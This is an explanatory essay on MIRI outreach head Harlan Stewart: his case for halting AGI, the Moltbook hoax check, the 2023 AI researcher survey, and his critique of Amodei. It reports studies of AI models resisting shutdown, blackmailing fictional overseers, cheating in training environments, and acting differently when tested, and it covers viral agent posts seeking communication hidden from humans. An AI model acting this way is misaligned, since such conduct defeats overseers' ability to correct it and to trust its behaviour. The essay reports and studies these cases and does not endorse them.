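# Harlan Stewart's public case for halting AGI development

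## Harlan Stewart's work, from AI Impacts to MIRI

Harlan Stewart runs outreach at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small American nonprofit that wants governments to stop anyone from building AI far more capable than people. He argues that nobody knows how to control such an AI, that building one with today's methods would very likely end in disaster, and that the world should agree on a halt and enforce it. Before MIRI he did research at AI Impacts, where he co-authored a 2023 survey of thousands of AI researchers about what they expected from their field.

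Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that can do the full range of intellectual work that people do. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. The mathematician I. J. Good described this idea in 1964, calling it an "ultraintelligent machine". *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (jefftk, 2026) quotes the passage at length. Good reasoned that because designing machines is intellectual work, such a machine could design better ones, and human intelligence would fall far behind. He thought it would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

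That proviso is roughly the alignment problem, the technical problem of making an AI reliably pursue the aims its makers intend. (Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching site at the University of Texas, defines it more broadly, as keeping an AI's actions in line with human interests. That is a taller order, since the makers' own aims could be bad.)

Stewart became interested in the subject around the end of 2014, when he came across James Barrat's *Our Final Invention*, a popular book on the dangers of advanced AI, in a used bookstore. He told the podcast host Liron Shapira, in *What Dario Amodei Misses In "The Adolescence of Technology"*, that he wondered why nobody was talking about this, and then thought somebody should get more people talking. He has a degree in applied mathematics and taught maths for a year before joining AI Impacts, a research group that tries to work out how AI will develop.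 Besides the survey, AI Impacts' *Harlan Stewart* page lists a post that used search volume to gauge public attention to ChatGPT and found that it got more than Taylor Swift.

MIRI hired Stewart as a communications generalist in February 2024, according to his colleague Mitchell Howe in *MIRI Communications Team 2024 Recap*. Some accounts date the hire to 2023, but MIRI's biography of him also gives 2024. In December 2025, MIRI's *Harlan Stewart* page listed him only under "Communications". By June 2026, MIRI listed him as Head of Outreach.

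Stewart's job is to get MIRI's message across, but he spoke for himself when Shapira invited him on to discuss his thread about an essay by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. He put the overall chance that superintelligent AI kills everyone at 60 to 90 percent. If someone built one tomorrow with current methods, he said, the chance of disaster would probably be over 90 percent. Most of his optimism comes from the possibility that people won't build it. He said he gave a range because he was only trying to state a belief more precisely, not measuring anything. When Shapira pressed him for one figure, he said 75 percent, though by then the question had shifted to whether the future would hold less value than the past.

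### Why MIRI took up communications

MIRI was founded in 2000, and its research helped to establish alignment as a field, according to *Malo Bourgon*, the Institute for Security and Technology's profile of MIRI's chief executive. In 2013 it cut back on public outreach to concentrate on mathematical research, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. It shifted in the opposite direction in January 2024, when the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research.

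Stewart (2024) summarised the reasons in *April 2024 Newsletter*, his first for MIRI. MIRI had become more pessimistic that anyone would solve the alignment problem in time, and more hopeful, "relatively speaking", that governments might agree to stop frontier AI development (work on the most advanced systems) for a very long time. That qualifier allows for thinking an international halt unlikely and still working for it, if the technical route looks worse. His next issue mentioned that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had helped change people's views. The models had impressed some at MIRI more than they expected, and had made it seem more plausible that world-destroying AGI needs few further algorithmic advances, or none.

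Gretta Duleba, who then managed the communications team, set out its plan in MIRI's communications strategy in May 2024. The aim was to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide, and MIRI has since drafted a treaty to do this. Duleba argued that legislators usually compromise, and that this would weaken a bill meant to keep humanity alive until it was useless. She thought they would pass strong enough laws only if they came to believe that misaligned superhuman AI would kill everyone, including their own children. The team therefore planned to be blunt. Several people had told Duleba to be more diplomatic. She answered that many organisations already took that approach, that some of their staff agreed with MIRI in private but softened their views in public, and that audiences know when someone is manipulating them.

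MIRI's main audience was policymakers and their staff, followed by the advisers they listen to, especially those with a national security background, and then the general public. MIRI left protests to others. It also left them demonstrations of frightening AI abilities, because by the time a demo could show the abilities that worry MIRI most, it would be too late. MIRI made a less dramatic request too, asking governments and labs to prepare an "off-switch", meaning international controls on compute (the computing power, mostly specialised chips, used to train and run AI) good enough to make a later halt possible. It still wants someone to build smarter-than-human AI once people know how to do it safely.

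It is hard to tell whether any of this persuades legislators. Duleba said the same about op-eds, podcasts and interviews, and so used a bit of everything. The team was also tiny, starting 2024 with two people and hiring three more. According to *MIRI's 2024 End-of-Year Update*, the organisation expected to spend $5.6 million that year. Howe admits in the recap that some of the team were disappointed by how little public writing they had produced.

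The strategy sorts the team's output into "rock" and "wave" content, which are MIRI's terms rather than Stewart's. Rock content, such as a website, a book or a long explainer, is proactive and meant to stay useful for years. Wave content reacts to events, appears mostly in the news and on social media, and soon goes stale. Duleba pictured a loop in which someone hears about AI risk on a talk show, looks MIRI up and reads the book, then follows an account or subscribes to the newsletter and keeps getting reminders.

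Stewart's documented work in 2024 was largely "wave" work. He and Duleba ran the press office, arranging interviews and answering journalists. He revived the newsletter, which had been dormant since July 2022. About twice a week he also wrote an internal digest of AI news, which he later began sharing with allied organisations. Of the new staff, he put the most effort into X (formerly Twitter), and Howe reports that he got the most traction there.

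Writing at that speed soon led Stewart to publish a claim he had to qualify. In MIRI's *May 2024 Newsletter* (2024), he cited a Politico article and wrote that not all the leading labs appeared to be honouring the voluntary agreements they had made at the AI Safety Summit, which Britain had hosted the previous November. A day later he added a note at the top saying that, having seen more discussion, he was now "highly uncertain" whether the labs had made specific commitments, what those commitments were, and whether anyone had broken them. He left the original sentence in place below the note.

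In the correction, Stewart says only that he is unsure, which is weaker than a retraction, but others told the same story more boldly. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #34* ran it under a headline about labs failing to uphold their commitments, and named OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as companies that had not shared models with Britain's AI safety institute before release. For the commitment, it quotes Prime Minister Rishi Sunak on labs and governments agreeing to "work together on testing" new models, which is vague enough that Stewart's second thoughts seem justified.

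### The book

Duleba's list of planned rock projects included a short book for general readers. It came out in the United States on 16 September 2025 as *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's best-known researcher, and Nate Soares, its president. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, so if any group anywhere builds one with anything like current techniques, it will kill everyone. They call for an immediate halt to its development.

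The campaign had run since May. In July, *MIRI Newsletter #123* called the book MIRI's major attempt to warn policymakers and the public, and offered online events with the authors to people who pre-ordered. On launch day, MIRI's *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" release day!* (2025) asked supporters to buy copies that week, because pre-orders and first-week sales both count towards the bestseller lists. It also asked for reviews, videos and essays, and offered to help reading groups, possibly by providing copies.

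The book succeeded as publicity. Stewart described it to Shapira as a New York Times bestseller, the Times profiled Yudkowsky, and The Atlantic ran a long excerpt. That attention doesn't show that readers agreed with the book, and even some of the endorsements MIRI chose to print stop short of its thesis. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in AI, called it a "thought-provoking scenario" that raises critical questions. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, recommended it for understanding why many people consider superintelligence uniquely risky. Fiona Hill, formerly of the US National Security Council, went further and called it an eloquent plea to step back from self-annihilation. The book also had hostile readers. A commenter on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* quoted a critical review by Clara Collier in the magazine Asterisk.

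Stewart's role in the book is undocumented. In its launch post, MIRI thanks the publisher, the publicist, the web developers and colleagues in general, but doesn't name him. MIRI's July 2025 newsletter, headed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, credits him with a separate piece, a reply to OpenAI's account of how it thinks about safety.

### The Moltbook check

A few months later, Stewart was in the news under his own name because of Moltbook, a Reddit-style forum that opened on 28 January 2026. Only AI agents could post there, and humans were supposed to watch. An agent is an AI that carries out tasks on somebody's behalf, and most of those on Moltbook ran on OpenClaw, software that lets an AI operate its owner's apps. Field (2026) explains in *Humans are infiltrating the social network for AI bots* how an agent joined. Its owner prompted it to look at the site. It could then open an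 account, which the owner could claim by posting a code on their own social media. After that the agent could, at least in theory, post without its owner.

Screenshots spread within days. Brown (2026), in *No, AI Isn't Plotting Humanity's Downfall on Moltbook*, collected the ones that frightened people: an agent proposing a language only agents could understand, another asking why they communicated in English, and another asking for private spaces away from human eyes. The New York Post said bots were plotting humanity's downfall.

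Stewart looked into the three most viral screenshots of agents discussing private communication. Two led back to agents whose human owners were marketing messaging apps for AIs, and the third showed a post that did not exist on the site. Engadget's *What the hell is Moltbook, the social network for AI agents?* (2026) quoted his comment on X that "a lot of the Moltbook stuff is fake." Fortune (2026) also reported the findings but credited them only to "one researcher".

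A commercial motive doesn't prove that a human wrote a post. An app maker's agent might still have composed the pitch by itself, and if it openly said whose agent it was, "fake" is a harsh word for the post. Three screenshots chosen because they went viral also can't establish how much of the rest was staged. But people were sharing these posts as evidence that AIs were conspiring, and Stewart gave good reasons to stop treating them that way. His later statements were more careful than the one on X. In *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world*, he told Huamani (2026) that the site probably held a mixture of human writing, AI writing, and AI writing on topics that a human had chosen.

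Security researchers soon found that people could easily manipulate the site. Huamani reports that the site claimed more than 1.6 million agents, but the security firm Wiz found only about 17,000 human owners in its database. Wiz researcher Gal Nagli had directed a single agent to register a million accounts, and he could edit any post on the site.

The most ambitious attempt to measure human influence was *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026), by a researcher at Tsinghua University. It used the fact that OpenClaw agents wake on a schedule, typically every four hours or more. An agent left alone should therefore post at fairly even intervals, and a human who keeps prompting it will disrupt that pattern. For each account, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by their mean, counting a result below 0.5 as autonomous and one above 1.0 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 accounts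 with at least five posts, Li classified 15.3 percent as autonomous and 54.8 percent as human-influenced, with the rest in between.

Li then traced six viral themes to their first appearance and found that none began with a clearly autonomous agent. Four, including the claims of consciousness and the anti-human manifestos, showed strong signs of human origin. A fifth, the agents' habit of writing about "my human", echoed the platform's instructions to them.

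The sixth theme, secret languages, was the closest to Stewart's screenshots and had the weakest evidence. Li couldn't classify the account that started it. After a 44-hour shutdown that forced owners to log their agents back in, anti-human content fell to about a seventh of its earlier share of posts, while talk of secret languages fell only from 0.75 to 0.48 percent. Li rated the origin of the secret-language theme "mixed". The study therefore supports Stewart's general suspicion better than it supports any claim that humans were behind all the talk of private communication. Li cites Stewart's findings as background without re-examining his three screenshots, and wrongly describes the screenshots as being about consciousness.

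The percentages also need some caution. Li found no significant association between the timing measure and either what accounts posted or who owned them, so Li relied mainly on the shutdown to validate the measure. But Li gives two explanations of what happened after the shutdown. In one passage, human-run agents returned first because every agent needed its owner to log it in again. In another, scheduled agents returned first because they didn't need their owners to do this. The figures behind the two passages cover different periods and might be reconciled, but the explanations contradict each other.

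Other studies avoid the timing problem by asking different questions. David Holtz of Columbia Business School, in *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026), examined the site's first three and a half days and found that 93.5 percent of comments got no reply and more than a third of messages were exact duplicates of viral templates. That doesn't look like plotting, though Holtz could not verify which content came from autonomous agents. *Form Without Function* (2026) attributes most of the site's dynamics to the agents' instructions. Posting volume and spam shifted overnight when firm rules changed, but the flattering tone and uniform vocabulary persisted and seem to come from the underlying models. *When Agents Talk* (2026) adds that owners write the files that set an agent's beliefs and personality, some tightly and some loosely. An agent can therefore pass Li's test for autonomy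 by posting at regular intervals while still repeating beliefs its owner gave it.

Stewart's check seemed to work against his own side, since he thinks AI will more likely than not kill everyone and he was debunking a widely shared story about AIs plotting in secret. But it also served MIRI, whose strategy depends on a reputation for straight talk that a hoax would have damaged. He still worried about AI scheming, which he told Field "is a real thing that we should care about", and he pointed to research in which OpenAI models tried to avoid shutdown and Anthropic models seemed to behave differently when they noticed a test. He called Moltbook "not a very clean experiment" because owners can steer their agents with prompts. He also told Huamani that the industry's explicit goal is autonomous agents that can do anything a human can, only better, and that in many senses it is getting there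 pretty quickly.

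## The 2023 survey of AI researchers

At AI Impacts, Stewart co-authored a survey of AI researchers on when machines would overtake people and how that would turn out. The team sent it out in October 2023 and got answers from 2,778 people, probably more than any earlier survey of the field. Grace, Stewart and colleagues published the results in January 2024 as a preprint, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published a journal version with more checks under the same title in October 2025.

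Both versions list five authors as equal contributors, including Stewart and Katja Grace, the lead researcher at AI Impacts. Stewart also co-authored the preregistration, a public plan of the study and its analysis. Neither version shows which parts were his, so he deserves no more credit or blame for particular choices than the other four.

### How the survey worked

The team collected the names of people who had published in 2022 at six leading AI venues (five conferences and a journal) and found 18,459 working email addresses. About 15 percent of those people answered. The previous survey, in 2022, had drawn on only two of the venues and had 738 respondents. For the 2023 survey, the team paid each participant $50 because a trial had shown that substantially more people answered when paid.

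The team assigned most questions at random, so each respondent gave dates for only four of 39 specific tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a bestseller. The team also asked when general human-level AI would arrive, using two definitions that it gave to different respondents. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labor (FAOL) means that, for any occupation, someone could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers. In both cases, respondents had to consider what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it.

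The team also randomly assigned respondents to one of two question formats. Half gave the probability that a milestone would be feasible within a set number of years. The other half gave the number of years until that probability reached 10, 50 and 90 percent. In both formats, each person supplied three points on a graph of probability against time.

Take an invented respondent, Ana, who puts HLMI at 10 percent within 5 years, 50 percent within 20 and 90 percent within 50. (These are also the median answers from people asked in that format, as Adamczewski reports in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024).) To estimate what Ana thinks about the years in between, the team fitted a gamma curve, which starts at zero today and climbs towards 100 percent. Two numbers fix its form, a shape $k$ and a scale $\theta$, and the probability that HLMI has arrived after $t$ years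 is

$$F(t)=\frac{1}{\Gamma(k)}\int_0^{t/\theta}u^{k-1}e^{-u}\,du$$

where $\Gamma(k)$ is a constant that makes the curve level off at 100 percent. A computer looks for the $k$ and $\theta$ that make the squared gaps between Ana's three probabilities and the curve as small as possible. A shape of 1.5 and a scale of 16.5 years give about 10, 51 and 89 percent, which is very close. On that curve, Ana's chance of HLMI by 2047 is 59 percent.

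Suppose a second invented respondent, Ben, is more sceptical, and his curve gives 11 percent by 2047. The combined forecast for that year is the plain average of the two, 35 percent. The team averaged all 1,714 usable HLMI answers this way for every year, and the headline date is the year when the averaged curve crosses 50 percent.

The method loses some information, since a curve with two adjustable numbers usually can't pass through three points. Adamczewski found that one respondent had given 90 percent at 150 years, where the fitted curve gave 99.98 percent. But when he used curves that matched every answer exactly, the combined forecast barely changed.

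### Two dates for the same event

| Milestone | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of HLMI | 2029 | 2027 |
| 50% chance of HLMI | 2060 | 2047 |
| 10% chance of FAOL | 2050 | 2037 |
| 50% chance of FAOL | 2164 | 2116 |

The date by which researchers gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving moved 13 years closer in a little over a year, after moving only one year between 2016 and 2022. ChatGPT came out between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The new venues don't explain the shift. In the journal version, Grace and colleagues compared people from the two original venues with everyone else and found that their HLMI dates differed by about three months. Their FAOL dates differed by about six years, which is still small compared with the 48-year drop in the overall FAOL date.

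The gap between 2047 and 2116 is much harder to explain. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, it is hard to see which occupation could take another 69 years to automate. Grace and colleagues say they don't know the reason, but they point to differences in how they asked the questions. They told only the HLMI group to assume that science would continue without major disruption. They asked the FAOL group first about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then asked them to name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about a particular job that is hard to automate may well lead people to give a later date. They also suggest that some people may have considered physical work only when asked about occupations, or may have estimated when automation would be adopted, despite the instructions.

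Averaging also makes 2116 look more like a shared opinion than it is. Adamczewski found that for the years around 2080 to 2100, the FAOL answers clustered near zero and near certainty. The combined curve crosses 50 percent at a date that few people in either group would choose.

In *AI Impacts Survey*, Zvi Mowshowitz would treat 2047 as what researchers think and use 2116 only for comparison with other years' answers to the same question. That is a reasonable guess about which group was thinking more clearly, but it discards the less exciting half of the data. Adamczewski found that HLMI had already received far more coverage than FAOL. He pooled the two and took the median instead of the mean, which gave a 20 percent chance of automation by 2048, 50 percent by 2073 and 80 percent by 2103. He has very little confidence that the median is the better choice. His most useful figure is probably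 the spread in the estimated chance of automation by 2048, which ranged from 1 to 60 percent among the middle half of respondents.

### The chance of extinction

Nearly all respondents divided 100 percent probability among five possible long-run effects of HLMI, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Each respondent also got one of three more direct questions.

| Question | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave 10% or more |
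|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" outcome, assuming HLMI exists | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| AI advances cause extinction or similarly permanent, severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| The same, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| Human inability to control AI causes the same | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |

The means are higher than the medians because a minority of respondents gave very high estimates. News reports sometimes confused the two. IT Brew's *What's so scary about AI besides human extinction* (2024), for example, called 5 percent the "average estimate", but the means were roughly two to four times that.

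The last row looks like a mistake in reasoning. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could end humanity, so it can't be more likely than all the ways together. Different people answered each version, so nobody contradicted themselves, but mentioning loss of control seems to have raised the estimates. Mowshowitz points out that the increase in the median from 5 to 10 percent is partly due to rounding. Hardly anyone answers 7 percent, so the median jumps once more than half of people say 10 or more.

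Sixty-eight percent of the researchers thought good outcomes from HLMI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of that group gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 percent chance. Stewart's own estimate for such outcomes, 60 to 90 percent, is far higher than most. Grace and colleagues report that only one respondent in ten put the chance at 25 percent or more.

### Who answered, and what they were asked

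Because 85 percent of invitees did not take part, people who fear AI may have been overrepresented among those who did. The team's invitations described the topic only as the future of AI progress, but they linked to earlier surveys that revealed the focus to anyone who looked. The team used public information to compare 369 respondents with 589 non-respondents. People working in industry were only 61 percent as common among those who answered. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69 percent as likely to respond as invitees in general, which fits a guess by Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher at Hugging Face, that busy senior people would ignore the email.

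These imbalances seem to matter little for the extinction figures. The median estimate was the same in industry and academia, and 59 percent of the highly cited group gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 percent chance, compared with 58 percent of all respondents. Among people with 20 or more years in their field, the share fell to 48 percent, which is still substantial.

Such checks can't detect people who stayed away because of their opinions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, says he read the questions and declined because many came from an "AI-doomer" perspective. The journal version reports that 492 people opened the survey and answered nothing, and some of them may have declined for the same reason. If all of them would have given extremely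 bad outcomes less than a 5 percent chance, the share of respondents giving at least 5 percent would fall from 58 to about 49 percent. That would no longer be a majority, but the general picture would stay the same. Nobody can do the same calculation for the roughly 15,000 people who never opened the survey.

Dietterich also objected that respondents had to assume, for some questions, that HLMI would be built. The question about long-run effects did include that assumption, but the three direct questions did not, and their answers were higher.

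Techdirt's *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You* had criticised the 2022 survey for asking about extinction without a time limit. The 2023 team tested this by giving some respondents a limit of 100 years, and the mean estimate fell only from 16.2 to 14.4 percent. Techdirt's other complaint, that "disempowerment of the human species" is vague, still applies. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, later regretted taking part because the questions specified no mechanism by which AI would kill everyone.

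Several critics thought the survey's agenda came from its funders. One of them, Open Philanthropy, backs effective altruism, a movement that worries a great deal about AI. In response, Grace told Scientific American that she had written a long piece of counterarguments to extinction from AI, and that her colleagues' beliefs varied more than people assumed. Funding can influence which questions a team asks, but it is a weaker explanation for how thousands of outsiders answered them.

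Framing is a more serious problem. Respondents asked for years put even odds of HLMI 17 years away, while those asked for probabilities put it 34 years away. Grace and colleagues averaged the two because they didn't know which was more accurate. They also cite a study by Ezra Karger and others in which college graduates' estimates of AI extinction risk differed by almost a factor of a million, depending on how the researchers asked. Estimates were much lower when people first saw the odds of other rare events. The journal version suggests that AI researchers' quantitative training may protect them from such a large effect, but the team didn't try the experiment on them, so the 5 percent figure could change a lot with how the question is asked.

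A later survey asked AI researchers what worried them most instead of asking for probabilities. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that only 3 percent named existential risk as their greatest concern, compared with 11 percent for malicious use and 9 percent for misinformation. Responsible AI UK treats this as a corrective to media hype. It doesn't conflict with the 2023 results, since someone can think extinction is 5 percent likely and still worry more about something that is already happening.

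### The forecasts three years later

Grace and colleagues warn that their respondents are experts in AI and not in forecasting, and the record so far supports this warning. For 15 of 18 tasks that also appeared in the 2016 survey, respondents in 2023 gave later dates than respondents had in 2016. Progress in many areas had therefore been slower than researchers expected for some years, but since the 2023 survey it has often been faster than they expected.

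Respondents in 2023 gave at least an even chance that by 2028 AI could build a payment-processing website from scratch, and could download and fine-tune an open language model without further human help. Both are feasible in late 2026. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that public models succeed half the time on tasks that have checkable answers and take skilled people up to 27 hours. These forecasts held up well, since success in 2026 is consistent with an even chance by 2028.

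Respondents gave AI a 50% chance of solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, within 27 years. Three years later, in September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem, which about 10,000 AI agents had found in 88 hours, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026). The forecast looks far too slow, although the survey's wording required the AI to work without more human input, and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished human work, which OpenAI denies seeing.

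The HLMI forecast of 2047 is also dated, because it reflects what researchers thought in 2023. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group known for expecting AI to advance quickly, has repeatedly moved its dates earlier. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers from late 2029 to mid 2028. By the group's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), its forecasters gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The 2023 survey gave HLMI a 10 percent chance by 2027. However, HLMI is a stricter standard, because it covers every task and also requires machines to be cheaper, and a handful of forecasters don't represent a whole field.

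### Faster or slower

The survey question most relevant to a halt asked what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that, of the 675 who answered, 35 percent wanted slower progress (4.8 percent "much slower" and 29.9 percent "somewhat slower") and 38 percent wanted faster progress (22.8 percent "somewhat faster" and 15.6 percent "much faster"). The other 26.9 percent preferred the current speed.

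The survey is hard to use in an argument for a halt. Fewer than one in twenty respondents chose "much slower", even though the team had told them to assume that any change would affect all projects equally, so they had no reason to fear that a rival would race ahead. Far more of them supported safety research. Seventy percent wanted society to give it a higher priority, and 54 percent called the alignment problem very important or among the most important in the field, though only 31 percent thought it more valuable to work on now than other problems in AI.

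A campaigner like Stewart can cite the survey as good evidence that many AI researchers take the risk of extinction seriously and that the concern isn't fringe. The survey can't establish that the true risk is 5 or 10 percent, and it doesn't show that most researchers want to stop AGI development.

Mowshowitz thinks the answers on speed make sense for people who expected HLMI around 2047, because slowing down between 2024 and 2029 would then achieve little. He would want to slow down if AGI could plausibly arrive within ten years, and would roughly keep the current pace otherwise. If respondents reasoned the same way, shorter timelines should have made some of them more willing to slow down, but the 2023 answers can't show whether that happened.

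## His criticism of how AI companies talk about safety

At MIRI, Stewart has criticised what AI companies tell the public. His broadest attack came in January 2026, when Dario Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay of about 20,000 words on the dangers ahead. Amodei asks readers to imagine 50 million minds, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appearing in a datacentre around 2027. He discusses risks including AI takeover, bioterrorism and mass unemployment, and concludes that the odds are good if people act decisively and carefully.

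Many readers welcomed Amodei's essay. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) presented it as a warning to the world. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, called it a must-read, though more for the remedies than the warnings. Stewart told Shapira that he was glad Amodei was engaging with the subject at all, and that he agreed with the essay's broadest message, that the stakes are very high and things could end very badly.

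Stewart objected to the rhetoric of *The Adolescence of Technology*. His thread, which Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, describes the bad parts of the essay as "iterations of the same messaging strategy" that the industry had used for two years. According to Stewart, companies misdescribe their critics without naming them, dismiss arguments as "theoretical", demand proof of danger when they should be proving safety, and predict superhuman AI within years while relying on trial and error to make it safe. He had already made most of these complaints about OpenAI in March 2025, in *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, which MIRI published in a series whose writers speak only for themselves.

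### "Doomerism"

Amodei asks people to avoid "doomerism", by which he means believing that doom is inevitable and, more generally, thinking about AI risk in a "quasi-religious way". He says some of the least sensible voices became the most prominent in 2023 and 2024, and called for extreme actions without the evidence to justify them. He thinks this made a backlash inevitable.

Stewart complained that Amodei calls worried people quasi-religious without saying who they are, so nobody can defend themselves. He also found it strange to do this while warning about a backlash, since he thought the description feeds the backlash. He told Shapira that if he thought doom was inevitable, he would just be relaxing.

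Amodei's footnotes support the complaint about names. He says he doesn't consider the opposite extreme, the view that AI could never turn dangerous unprompted, a straw man. He names the AI researcher Yann LeCun as someone who holds that view, but names nobody at the pessimistic end.

Stewart's complaint about the word "inevitable" is weaker. Yudkowsky and Soares do predict disaster if anyone builds superintelligence with current techniques, and Stewart nearly agrees, but they deny that anyone has to build it. Amodei conflates the two claims. However, he also rejects the one MIRI makes, writing that misalignment is not inevitable "or even probable" from first principles, so he and Stewart do disagree about that. Amodei also grants that many people have thought soberly about the risks for years, and he is just as critical of prophecies of salvation.

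Amodei is less fair when he says that pessimists assume an AI "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal". Stewart replied that anyone who wants three things can put them in one sentence and call it a goal. The well-known thought experiment about an AI that wants only paperclips uses one goal because that is easier to think about. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Yudkowsky says a superintelligence with a hundred wants would give exactly the same results. Amodei does have evidence of his own, since Anthropic's researchers find that models pick up a wide range of humanlike motivations from human writing. Stewart doubts that anyone can yet tell what drives the behaviour they observe, or whether it is humanlike at all.

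### What counts as evidence

The main argument for expecting AI to seek power is instrumental convergence, the claim that the same means, such as resources and self-preservation, serve very different goals. Amodei says that pessimists mistake this "vague conceptual argument" for definitive proof. He thinks people who don't build AI systems every day badly underestimate how easily a clean-sounding story can be wrong. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* has a milder version of this view. The company says it learns about safety from iterative deployment (releasing successive AI systems and observing how each behaves) "rather than just theoretical principles".

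Stewart thinks theory and evidence can't be cleanly separated, because any prediction about something new needs a theory of how past observations apply to it. In his response to OpenAI, he points out that many large animals went extinct around the time humans reached their region, and takes the last 50,000 years as evidence that more intelligent minds have a powerful advantage over less intelligent ones. Researchers could test this further by building AI smarter than themselves and competing with it, but he says they have no scientific duty to run an experiment they expect to kill everyone.

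Stewart overstates OpenAI's position when he says it implies that only building more frontier models can yield meaningful evidence. OpenAI wrote "rather than *just*", which leaves room for other sources of evidence, and in the same passage it warns against assuming that lessons from earlier models will hold for later ones.

The best example for Amodei's side comes from Anthropic's training of its AI, Claude. Researchers told Claude not to cheat in environments where cheating was possible. It cheated anyway, decided that it was a "bad person", and became destructive in other ways. They solved this by telling it to cheat whenever it could, because that would help them understand the environments. I doubt anyone would have worked this out from first principles. But the researchers could try again because Claude couldn't yet do much harm, and they might not get a second try with a superintelligence.

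MIRI's record with theory is also mixed. A commenter on MIRI's communications strategy noted that Yudkowsky had expected a small group to write a self-improving AI in a basement, had mocked the neural-network approach that succeeded, and had played down the importance of compute. The commenter still thought theoretical arguments mattered. Yudkowsky could have misjudged how people would build AI and still be right about what a very capable one would do, but his mistakes are a reason to be less confident than he is.

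In one Anthropic test, Claude sometimes blackmailed fictional employees who controlled its shutdown button. A member of Anthropic's alignment-science team said the point was "to have something to describe to policymakers" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Some critics call tests like this entrapment. Amodei replies that ordinary training may contain similar traps that nobody notices until it is too late, and that the cheating problem arose in real training environments. That is a good reply, but it makes his request for more evidence harder to understand. Stewart told Shapira that there were already lots of demonstrations and wondered what else Amodei would need to see.

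### The burden of proof

Stewart thinks the companies bear the burden of proof. In his view, if a company says it is building minds much smarter than people, can't say how to control them, and admits that they might wipe everyone out, it has to show that they won't. In the thread, he accused companies of reversing this burden by asking for "definitive proof" of destruction before they change course.

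Amodei used the phrase to describe what pessimists wrongly think they have, not the evidence he requires. Before governments take much more significant action, he asks for "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger" and enough detail to write rules that might work. Stewart admitted to Shapira that he was combining sentiments from different parts of the essay.

Amodei says a credible risk is enough for Anthropic to accept significant burdens, but laws also burden people who don't believe in the danger, and there is some chance they are right. Badly aimed rules can waste time without improving safety, and then discredit later attempts. He would therefore start with laws that make companies disclose what they find, and add stronger rules if the findings are bad. He also says the search must be open to evidence that there is no danger. Lawfare, a legal and national security publication,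 used his point about uncertainty to criticise bills that treat AI as a static technology.

Mowshowitz agrees that very costly measures need better evidence and a broader consensus. He objects that Anthropic has used the same reasoning against narrow measures, including California's AI safety bill SB 1047.

Stewart had looked for precedents in December 2023, in AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world*. During the Manhattan Project, some physicists feared that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere. The writer Pearl Buck recalled Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, saying that he would have stopped if the chance of ignition had come out above roughly three in a million. Hans Bethe, another leader, said there was never any such probability because ignition was impossible. In 1999, physicists checked whether a new collider at Brookhaven National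 Laboratory could destroy the planet, and a report published by CERN called a limit of two in a hundred million on that risk "safe and stringent". The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that he might accept a 2 percent risk from AI if it answered humanity's greatest questions.

| Decision | Acceptable chance of extinction | Expected deaths, counting only people then alive |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb (Compton) | 3 in a million | about 7,000 |
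| Collider (CERN report) | 2 in 100 million | 120 |
| Powerful AI (Aaronson) | 2 in 100 | about 160 million |

The physicist Adrian Kent thought even the collider figure was too lax, since nobody would let the experiment run if it were certain to kill 120 people. The median AI researcher's estimate of 5 to 10 percent is above every limit in the table.

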